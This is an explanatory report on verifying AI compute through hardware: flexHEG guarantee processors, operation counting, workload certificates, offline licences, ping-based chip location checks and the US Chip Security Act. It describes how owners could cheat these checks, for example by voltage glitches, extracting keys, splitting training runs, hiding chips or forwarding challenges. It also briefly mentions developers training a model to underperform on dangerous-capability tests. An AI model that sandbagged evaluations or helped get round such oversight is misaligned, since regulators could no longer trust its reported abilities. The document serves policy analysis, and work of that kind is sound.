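The guarantee processor would accept a new rule only if enough named parties had signed it. Suppose the rules require four signatures out of five. The processor hashes the update, checks each signature against its list of five public keys, ignores duplicates and installs the update if at least four are valid. An update can also change the list or the number of signatures required.

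An owner who disliked a new rule could choose not to install it. To prevent this, the authority could require the chip to have a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest acceptable version of the rules. Petrie and colleagues give three months as a possible renewal interval. Davidad suggests that rules might change as often as every 10 minutes, so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency. But owners would then have little time to find a mistake in a rule before it took effect.

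Davidad also wants an update to be able to permanently rule out certain later updates. Otherwise, the signatories could later turn the guarantee processor into a tool for spying on the owner. Petrie and colleagues, who include Davidad, consider such permanent restrictions infeasible for early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "back door" in a formal language, then enforce the definitions with firmware that nobody could ever repair. The group also expects early versions to need physical inspections and a register of owners, both of which Davidad had hoped to avoid.

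### Firmware, retrofitted or built in?

Petrie and Aarne compare several ways to add these checks to AI chips.

| Version | Security | Time to deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Software in existing TEEs | Makes records harder to fake, but the owner can run other software instead | Shortest |
| New firmware | Runs on the AI chip itself, but is only as secure as the existing hardware | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
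| Retrofitted hardware | Outsiders can inspect it separately, but the owner may be able to detach it or feed it false data | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Integrated hardware | Hardest to remove or deceive | 3.7–7.9 years |

New firmware usually needs the chip maker's signature, so outsiders can't add it without the maker's help. But an attacker may be able to bypass the signature check with a voltage glitch, a brief electrical disturbance during the check.

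For integrated hardware, chip makers might need one to four years to change all the leading designs, and the older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for training the most advanced models. If the makers began work in October 2026, the transition would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that flexHEG should ideally be ready for large-scale use by 2027. Only the less secure versions could have come close to that date.

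### Counting one training run

Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations.

This is just above the EU's threshold. At 38% of top speed, the total would be about 9.85 × 10^24, just below it. A regulator who knew only the number of chips and the dates couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, so the chips have to count the operations themselves. The H100 already has counters for this, but Ansari considers them weak evidence if the owner is dishonest, because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them.

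Adding up the counts is difficult because chips pass results back and forth, so the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 5 billion operations and sends the result to chip B. B performs another 3 billion and returns its result with a total of 8 billion for both chips. If A adds this to its own 5 billion, it gets 13 billion, although the two chips performed only 8 billion.

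Petrie and Aarne avoid this double counting by keeping a separate entry for each chip.

1. Each chip restarts with its memory empty and its count at zero.
2. Whenever it sends data, it attaches a log of every chip that contributed to the data and how many operations each one performed.
3. The receiving chip adds any new entries to its own log. If a chip appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.
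4. At the end, the guarantee processor adds up the entries and signs the total.

In the example, A's final log lists 5 billion for A and 3 billion for B, which gives the correct total of 8 billion. A log for 10,000 chips would take up only about 280 kilobytes. The 10,000 entries for the full training run would average about 1.04 × 10^21 operations each. The company could keep the exact figures private and publish a signed statement that training the model took fewer than 2 × 10^25 operations.

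### Split runs and undeclared chips

A company could try to stay under the threshold by splitting the run. It would train the model for 15 days, save it, restart the chips and describe the remaining 15 days of training as a new project. Each half would use about 5.2 × 10^24 operations. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the developers of the language model BLOOM could have presented its 5.8 × 10^23 operations as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each.

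If a company simply split a training run in two to stay under a compute limit, FlexHEG's logs would reveal it, because the saved model would carry the first run's log into the second. The company might then remove the log and re-enter the half-trained model disguised as training data. To prevent this, the interlock would hash all data from outside and require either an auditor's signature or a long delay before the chips could use it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 operations would take 10 restarts and at least 30 months.

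Undeclared chips are a harder problem. If the company declared 9,000 of its chips and hid the other 1,000, the declared ones would correctly report about 9.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The interlocks might detect hidden chips that sent results to the declared ones, because the data would have no log. But neither interlocks nor attestation reports would detect a run that took place entirely on hidden chips.

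A Verifier who knows how many chips a company has can at least check whether the company has accounted for all their time. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the company's signed records cover only 6 million, the missing 1.2 million would be enough for about 1.7 × 10^24 operations at the same speed. To find undeclared chips, the Verifier needs other evidence, such as factory records and inspections.

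### Workload certificates

A count of operations doesn't show what they were for. A company could say that 80% of its computing served users when it had used the whole data centre for training. Hardware-backed workload certificates, signed records of what a cluster did, could expose the false claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, outlines how a cluster might produce them.

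1. When the company loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or serving a model, and where in memory the model and data are.
2. Protected system software on the chips checks the declaration. During training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.
3. The chips sign a certificate that identifies the model, code and data.
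4. A secure counter records how many certificates the chips have made, so the company can't quietly delete one.

Checking the declaration is the hardest step. A company could hide a forbidden model's weights inside harmless-looking output, so the software has to examine the cluster's internal activity as well. Ansari reports that existing classifiers can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested them against people trying to evade detection. Even with honest users, 95% accuracy would mean about 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs.

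A certificate could also show which model passed a test. The company loads its model and the evaluator loads the test, both encrypted, and the protected hardware reveals only the score. The certificate ties the score to that model's hash, so the company couldn't later pass off another model as the one tested. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues. The method doesn't stop a developer from training a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem.

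Certificates from the AI chip are only as trustworthy as the chip's security, and chip security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. If a hardware flaw forced owners to replace 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, they would pay $120 billion. This is a strong argument for flexHEG's separate guarantee processor, which makers could replace without replacing the AI chip, but a device outside the chip has to infer some of what happens inside it.

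### Offline licensing

An offline licence is a signed permission that lets a chip work for a limited time or number of operations. The chip's owner can deliver it by any route, such as a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. The chip checks the signature, counts down its allowance, and slows or stops when it runs out. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a 30-day training run would take more than eight years.

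Licences expire because an owner could easily block a command to stop the chip. But if a licence limits running time instead of expiring on a calendar date, the owner could leave chips idle and save their allowances for a large secret run.

A licence check needs little space on the chip. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Each block would use 40,000 transistors, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat blocks all over the chip. But Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for good protection against side channels and voltage glitches.

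Whoever issues the licences could abuse the power to shut down an owner's chips. Several parties could share that power, as with flexHEG's rule updates. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement in which a few of the company's own chips issue the licences while the Verifier monitors them. The Verifier would learn about every licence but couldn't refuse one.

### How ready are these mechanisms?

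In April 2026, Ansari graded 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware as "ready" (at least a working prototype exists), "near-term" (only engineering remains), "needs research" (the idea is plausible but has no working prototype) or "speculative" (nobody has a clear way to build it).

| Mechanism | Grade |
|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Ready |
| Classifying workloads | Ready for cooperative users; near-term against evasion |
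| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Ready for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research |
| Tracking chips' locations | Near-term in software; needs research in hardware |
| Tracing chips through the supply chain | Ready for trade data; near-term for a chip registry |
| Attesting workloads with TEEs | Needs research |
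| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research |
| FlexHEG claims | Needs research |
| Remote attestation with licences | Near-term with commercial hardware; needs research against states |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |
| Physical inspection | Ready |
| Denying access to cloud computing | Ready |
| Limits on connections between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
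| Off-switches in chips | Needs research |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Needs research technically; speculative politically |
| Export controls | Ready |
| Licences for large training runs | Ready as reporting rules; needs research in hardware |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Ready for equipment limits and monitoring; near-term for full control |

The grades are based on published work, not new tests. Administrative measures are mostly ready, but the mechanisms that a Verifier who distrusts the company would want still need research. A "ready" grade also doesn't mean that a mechanism works well. Export controls exist, for example, but smugglers can get around them.

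A few prototypes address parts of the problem. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. An owner would find it hard to falsify these measurements without altering the hardware. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an earlier demonstration that let a model's owner lease it to a borrower the owner didn't trust. Mithril Security, a start-up, put the model in a TEE on the borrower's Intel processor. The owner could measure how much the borrower used the model and switch it off, while the borrower couldn't copy the weights. Its makers warned that the system ran on ordinary processors and still needed protection against some hardware attacks. It relied on Intel's SGX, which the Battering RAM and WireTap attacks defeated in 2025.

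Building a complete flexHEG would be a modest project by chip industry standards. Petrie and Aarne set out a programme costing between $10 million and $100 million. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining them into a working system. IFP proposes a three-year public programme of about $30 million to produce a mature prototype, which industry would then develop into a product. The proposal's author also worked on the flexHEG reports, so the proposal isn't an independent judgement that the money would be enough.

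### Checks that need no new chips

A company could use a zero-knowledge proof, which needs no special hardware, to show that a particular model achieved a certain test score. It would publish a fingerprint of the model's weights, run the test and produce a proof that the score came from those weights. IFP calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. If, for illustration, a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the work itself, proving the 30-day training run would occupy the same 10,000 chips for about 82 years.

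Proofs that took less computation would help with claims about a particular model. But a proof that one computation was correct doesn't show that the company ran no others, so the Verifier would still have to account for the chips.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could start much sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators with good access could ask engineers why a run took place and notice plans that chips don't record. But they couldn't watch thousands of chips all day, and the company would have to trust them with its secrets. Hardware records could give evaluators a reliable list of runs to ask about.

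Whistleblowers provide another check. Suppose 100 employees know about a forbidden training run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A company could lower that chance by telling fewer people or choosing them for their loyalty, so Baker and colleagues consider the method's effectiveness unclear.

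Within one country, these methods may be good enough without flexHEG. A regulator can demand records from cloud companies, interview staff under legal penalties and send inspectors to a data centre. Petrie and Aarne accept that trusted intermediaries such as cloud companies could check the use of AI chips under domestic regulation. Attestation from existing chips could supplement this work, because a company would find it hard to hide from its own government a major effort to break the chips' security. The case for flexHEG is stronger when there is no government or inspector that both the Prover and the Verifier trust.

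### Is computing a good measure of capability?

Even a perfect count of operations may become a poor guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If better algorithms halved the amount needed each year, a model that once took 10^25 operations would take 1.25 × 10^24 after three years. A company could then train it in 30 days with about 1,200 of the chips in the earlier example, and a fixed threshold would no longer cover it.

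Developers can also add capability after the main training run. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of data, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in that run. A model may also do better if it uses more computing for each answer, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computing.

FlexHEG could close one of these loopholes. A company might train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model below the threshold. Counting only the operations used to train the smaller model would leave out the teacher's. If both models ran on flexHEG chips, the teacher's answers would carry their own log, so flexHEG's log would include the teacher's operations. FlexHEG wouldn't help if the company used a published teacher that someone else had trained on ordinary chips.

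Updatable rules would make it easy for regulators to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. But a lower threshold would cover more universities and small companies, whose work is mostly harmless. The many older and consumer chips that have no guarantee processor would also matter more. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG could govern only the most computing-intensive AI work.

Defenders of compute governance can reply that the count is most useful for deciding which models need closer examination. A company that trains a model with 10 times as much computing as any before it should probably test the model carefully, even if smaller models can be dangerous too. The hardware could then certify the test results, which are more direct evidence of what the model can do. Neither the count nor the test would reveal what a user intends. If someone asks a model to look for flaws in a bank's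 software, the chip cannot detect whether they plan to repair the flaws or exploit them.

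## Can AI chips be made to prove where they are?

An AI chip can show roughly where it is by replying quickly to a signal from a nearby server, because no reply can travel faster than light. This is one form of location verification, which can also use inspections or records. Location verification requires much less of a chip than counting operations or certifying workloads, and it is the part of hardware-based governance closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of it for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

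The aim of location verification is to catch smugglers. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chips often pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers on the way to their users, which gives smugglers several chances to divert them (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

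### Timing a signal

GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and an attacker can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Brass and Aarne argued for locating chips by timing signals instead. They expected this method to be much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

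Suppose an exporter has permission to sell a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. A trusted organisation runs a landmark server, a computer at a known location, in the same city.

1. The landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's public key.

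The signal has to travel the distance d twice, at no more than the speed of light, c. If the round trip takes time t, then

d ≤ c × t / 2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300,000 km/s × 0.01 s / 2 = 1,500 km away. Light travels about a third more slowly through glass fibre, so the chip is within about 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre all the way. A cautious Verifier would use the larger figure, because a dishonest owner could send the signal by radio for part of the route. Either figure rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur.

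The chip is probably much closer than the limit, since signing takes time and cables rarely run straight. The check can't show exactly where the chip is, but officials can rule out that it is beyond the limit, as Grunewald writes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A slow reply proves little, because the chip might be in China or the network might be busy.

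### What network delay costs

Every millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the distance limit. If the data centre is 50 km from the server, a signal can make the round trip through fibre in half a millisecond. If congestion and indirect routes add 19.5 milliseconds, the limit grows to 3,000 km, which no longer rules out Shenzhen. The server can repeat the check and keep the fastest reply, since one quick reply shows that the chip is close.

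The precision required depends on geography. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark server there would need a chip's reply within one millisecond, including the time the chip spends signing, to show that the chip is not in China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest placing many landmark servers near countries where the risk of smuggling is high.

Several servers can narrow down the location. Each reply puts the chip inside a circle around the server that received it, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. If two servers are 1,000 km apart and the chip is within 600 km of each, the overlap is about 200 km wide and 660 km long. A third server could shrink it further. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that internet providers could also supply maps of their networks for comparison.

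An owner who slows the replies only makes the circles larger, so they still contain the chip's true position. But if the Verifier uses delays to estimate distances rather than to set upper limits on them, slowing some replies can make the chip seem to be somewhere else. An owner could also use private fibre to make the replies faster than the Verifier expects. For example, a Verifier might accept a 20-millisecond reply as evidence that the chip is within 500 km, because signals usually take that long to travel that far and back over a busy network. Over a direct fibre link, a chip 2,000 km away could reply in the same time.

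### When the key is stolen

The timing is evidence of a chip's location only if that chip signed the reply. If the owner moves the chip to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward each challenge, the extra journey adds at least 17 milliseconds, which reveals the move. But if the owner has extracted the chip's private key, the computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the replies itself without that delay, wherever the chip is.

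Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia didn't design its confidential computing system to resist advanced attacks by someone who has the chip. They suggest that an attacker might extract the keys with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. An attacker might also exploit the firmware. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the H100 seems to have a defence against reinstalling old firmware, which might contain known flaws, but the defence is probably not secure enough. Verifiers who needed better protection might have to wait for new chips.

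An attacker could also take over a landmark server and report false times. No protection on the AI chip would prevent this, so the Verifier has to secure the servers too.

### Identifying chips by their manufacturing differences

Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. A server would compare the chip's responses with those its maker recorded before the sale, as with a physical unclonable function, but the method runs as software on existing GPUs.

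In one test, the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. A random number, called a seed, determines which threads (small streams of instructions) take part and how long each one waits. Each new seed produces a different pattern, so the owner can't reuse an old answer.

The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud service and ran the test 10 times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They used eight of every 10 runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, although with so few chips the true rate could be as low as 98.5%.

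A real system would have to distinguish far more than 24 chips. Even if the single-run error rate stayed at 1.2%, one round of tests on 100,000 chips would misidentify about 1,200. The researchers still need to find out whether the fingerprint survives transport, restarts and temperature changes, all of which an exported chip is likely to go through.

Speed is a harder problem for location checks, because each run of the fingerprint test takes about 2.9 seconds. If the owner could finish a run 1% faster, for example by overclocking the chip, he would save 29 milliseconds. Light can travel 4,350 km and back in that time, so the check couldn't tell Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen. It wouldn't help to measure the distance with a quick signed reply and use the fingerprint only to confirm the chip's identity, because an owner with a stolen key could answer the quick check in Kuala Lumpur and forward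 the fingerprint test to the chip in Shenzhen.

### Chips that don't answer

A chip can't respond to a location check while it is in a crate or a warehouse, so smugglers can divert it before the first check. It also can't respond from a data centre that is cut off from the internet. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) describes a Reuters report that US officials used a separate method to follow chips in transit, hiding tracking devices in shipments they considered risky. These devices can work while the servers are switched off, as long as the smugglers don't find them.

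If a chip should be in use but doesn't respond to location checks, that can be a reason to investigate. But honest owners' chips also stop responding when they fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which about 0.45% a year needed replacing. At that rate, about 4,500 of every million exported chips would fail each year. If 500 chips sold to one new customer never responded at all, that would be much more suspicious than 500 failures spread across many data centres.

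### Comparing the methods

The most thorough recent comparison is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026. They judged whether each method's results are verifiable and accurate, whether the method is secure against cheating, and whether inspectors can repeat it. Only physical inspections and ping checks, which time signals as described above, met all four criteria. The table combines these judgements with Avellar and Grunewald's earlier effectiveness ratings for several of the same methods.

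| Method | Effectiveness rating | Meets CSET's four criteria? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping checks | High | Yes | Stolen keys and chips that are offline |
| Physical inspections | High | Yes | High cost and staged equipment |
| Posting randomly chosen chips to an inspector | High | No | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
| Video inspections | Medium | No | Staged or AI-generated footage |
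| Export documents | Low | Not listed separately | Forged papers |
| Inventory software | Not rated | No | Not secure enough |
| GPS | Not rated | No | Fake signals and thick walls |

The two groups disagree most about mailing chips to an inspector. The regulator would pick a serial number at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald rate this highly because an owner would struggle to bring a chip back from another country in time. They admit that the owner could send a different chip with the right label. Embassy staff would therefore need to switch the chip on and check its key, which brings back the problem of stolen keys.

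Physical inspections can fail too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers put non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers in place of servers they had already shipped. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. An inspector who required the servers to sign a fresh challenge would have been more likely to notice that they didn't work.

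The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in the simulations. The simulations had to rely on assumptions about smugglers' behaviour, and there is little experience to test those assumptions against. Feldgoise and his colleagues still want inspectors to follow up suspicious results, because a ping can't show what happened to a missing chip.

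Brass and Aarne, whom Avellar and Grunewald cite, estimated that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. For a million chips, the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip each year. These estimates don't include the cost of inspectors to investigate missing chips. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial" and argues that the method's limitations have received too little attention.

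The CSET team recommends letting companies try different methods first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, could then require the ones that work or keep the rules flexible. The team says a single organisation should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. It also recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmark servers, so that chip makers don't check their own customers.

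### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to one year and listed acceptable methods, including ping checks, periodic audits, and certificates from American companies that kept control of their chips abroad.

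The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 26 March 2026 that it had advanced the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was unanimous, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The committee's version requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern, but only as far as practicable. The Commerce Department could therefore choose periodic audits without requiring any pings.

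In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for periodic audits. The Super Micro case supports this objection. Rehman would prefer inspections at random or at very short notice. Rehman also calculates that requirements for more advanced mechanisms might not take effect until about four years after the bill became law, because the Commerce Department would have two years to assess the mechanisms and up to two more to require them.

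The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, gave a different account of Nvidia's view in an interview with MIT Technology Review in November. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs.

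The association and Nvidia's engineers may have meant different things by "feasible". Researchers have already built a rough ping check for the H100, so measuring the delay is possible. It is much less certain that a large system could withstand determined smugglers.

Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman, writes in Townhall that he fears new chip rules would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. He points to 1998, when Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. His comparison is more persuasive against sales bans, such as those in another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, than against a location check. An inexpensive check might even make officials more willing to approve exports, as supporters of the location-check bill hope.

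Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also objects that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Kuala Lumpur over the internet, and the chip would pass every location check. Closing this gap requires rules for cloud companies as well, and the Commerce Department introduced some in November 2026.

Opponents also worry that the Act would force companies to install kill switches, and Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about possible back doors. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, says the text explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only prevents the Act from being read as an order to require them. It doesn't ban them. Checking a chip's location by measuring the delay of its signed reply doesn't require a way to shut the chip down.

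### The defence bill

Supporters chose to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A companion to the Act went into the Senate's version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

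Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed, approved it on 3 December. The next day, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that the Act would be in the final defence bill with few changes. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill before the president could sign it. The Act was set to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, although the CSET team had judged inventory tools not secure enough. If the one-year deadline survives and the bill becomes law in December 2026, the first requirements will be due by December 2027.

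### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia began tracking some of its customers' chips before Congress required it. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a service that helps data centre operators monitor their GPUs. Nvidia's statement, quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, described a "customer-installed software agent" that uses data from the chips. TechInformed reported that the location feature would come first to Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than earlier generations. The feature estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers.

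On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs and that US officials will be able to use its records in audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips are still there.

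These rules should help with customers who want to keep buying from Nvidia. They are less useful against a front company that buys one large shipment, never installs the software and disappears. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it could lose a customer by reporting a diversion. The rules would be more convincing if an independent organisation ran the servers.

### How much of this is verified hardware?

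Inspections, export documents and company certificates can track hardware, but they don't verify it in the sense used so far. A ping check comes closer because it relies on a signature from the chip. If the key is secure, the check shows that a particular chip was within a certain distance of a server at a certain moment. Like any attestation, it assumes that the chip's design and manufacture are sound, and that Nvidia's closed firmware and keys can be trusted.

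American regulators may accept this, since Nvidia is subject to American law and the regulators mainly want leads on smuggling. A check can be useful for that even if skilled smugglers can beat it. A treaty between rival governments would need stronger evidence, because a government could afford to extract many keys and might not trust Nvidia at all.

A flexHEG guarantee processor could answer pings from inside a sealed enclosure, which would protect the key much better than current chips do. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, adding this feature to a finished flexHEG would probably take less than a year. But a strong flexHEG would make location less important, because the chip would follow its rules wherever it was.

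## Could rival states trust the same hardware?

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit how much computing power either may use to train an AI model. A Chinese data centre runs on chips that an American company designed and a Taiwanese foundry made, and a device beside the chips signs a record of their work. Both governments have to trust the record. China, the host, worries that the device will leak Chinese secrets or let Washington shut the data centre down. The United States, the inspector, worries that Chinese engineers, who have daily access to the device, will tamper with it.

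A device that reassures one state can alarm its rival. If American engineers built it and kept the design secret, China would find it harder to tamper with but couldn't check it for spying. If Chinese engineers built it, the Americans would have no reason to believe its records. Researchers have worked on the same problem in nuclear arms control since the early 1990s.

### Checking a warhead without revealing its design

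Treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly limited missiles and bombers, and inspectors have not checked the warheads directly. One reason, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), is that both sides keep their weapon designs secret. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. A future treaty might require states to dismantle warheads, and inspectors would then have to confirm that each one was real. They could do this by measuring the warhead's radiation, but a full measurement might also reveal how much nuclear material it contains and how that material is arranged.

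An information barrier takes the full measurement but shows only whether the object passed. The host must be sure that nothing else gets out, and the inspector must be sure that no hidden switch lets a fake object pass. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that no system had met both conditions after 30 years of research. Most prototypes relied on fairly complex electronics, and one ran a version of Windows XP.

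Kütt and Glaser's own device compares each object with a template, the radiation pattern of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors could obtain one by choosing a deployed missile at random and watching the host remove its warhead. The device counts gamma rays in 12 energy ranges and calculates

χ² = sum of (M − T)² / T

where T is the template's count in a range and M is the new object's count. The table shows an invented example with three ranges.

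| Energy range | Template | Genuine warhead | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 410 | 300 |
| Middle | 300 | 285 | 350 |
| High | 100 | 105 | 150 |
| χ² | – | 1.25 | 58.3 |

If the two governments had agreed to accept any result below 10, the genuine warhead would pass and the fake would fail. The inspector would see only a light, not the counts. However, the device has to store the template, which is itself secret.

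### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser built their device around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, is a 1970s design with only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors, so both governments could know what every part of it does. The chip is also so slow that hidden software would have little spare processing power to use.

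The 6502's age is an advantage too. A manufacturer 40 years ago had no reason to sabotage a processor for warhead inspections, and could not have known what software an inspection device would run. Someone could still counterfeit the chip today, but inspectors could guard against this by picking old chips at random from a large stock, since manufacturers may have produced as many as 10 billion.

In tests with small laboratory sources, the device could detect subtle differences in radiation within two to three minutes. The researchers did not test it on warheads. They had to design two new circuit boards to connect the detector to the computer, and the argument from age doesn't apply to those boards.

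Kowitt and colleagues built a device with no digital chips. It fires neutrons at an object and counts the ones that get through at two agreed energies, chosen because particular types of uranium absorb them. The device consists of about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, that an inspector can X-ray or test one by one. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness sits in the beam, so the two counts don't reveal the object's properties.

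The researchers used the device to tell highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. They acknowledge that someone could swap a part at the factory or in the post, and they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, the cables or the power supply.

### What carries over to a data centre

An inspector of AI chips could also receive a yes-or-no answer instead of the underlying data. The two governments could agree beforehand on what to measure, and could use hardware simple enough for both to examine.

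The old 6502 processor itself would be of little use. Kütt and Glaser's device can record at most about 20,000 gamma rays a second, which is far too slow for the data that passes through an AI chip. Old chips that nobody had a reason to sabotage can't replace the AI chips either, because a Blackwell GPU has about 49 million times as many transistors as a 6502.

Inspecting a data centre is also harder than inspecting a warhead. A warhead stays the same for the few minutes it takes to measure, but a data centre runs new programs for years, which gives its owner time to look for a way to cheat. Inspectors have no template for a permitted training run, because two permitted runs may look nothing alike. They need a rule that software can check, such as a limit on the number of operations.

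### Designing and building the device together

The two governments have no practical way to check a finished AI chip without destroying it. Watching its design and manufacture instead would reveal the trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. The report therefore favours putting simpler hardware around the AI chips, so that neither side has to trust the chips themselves.

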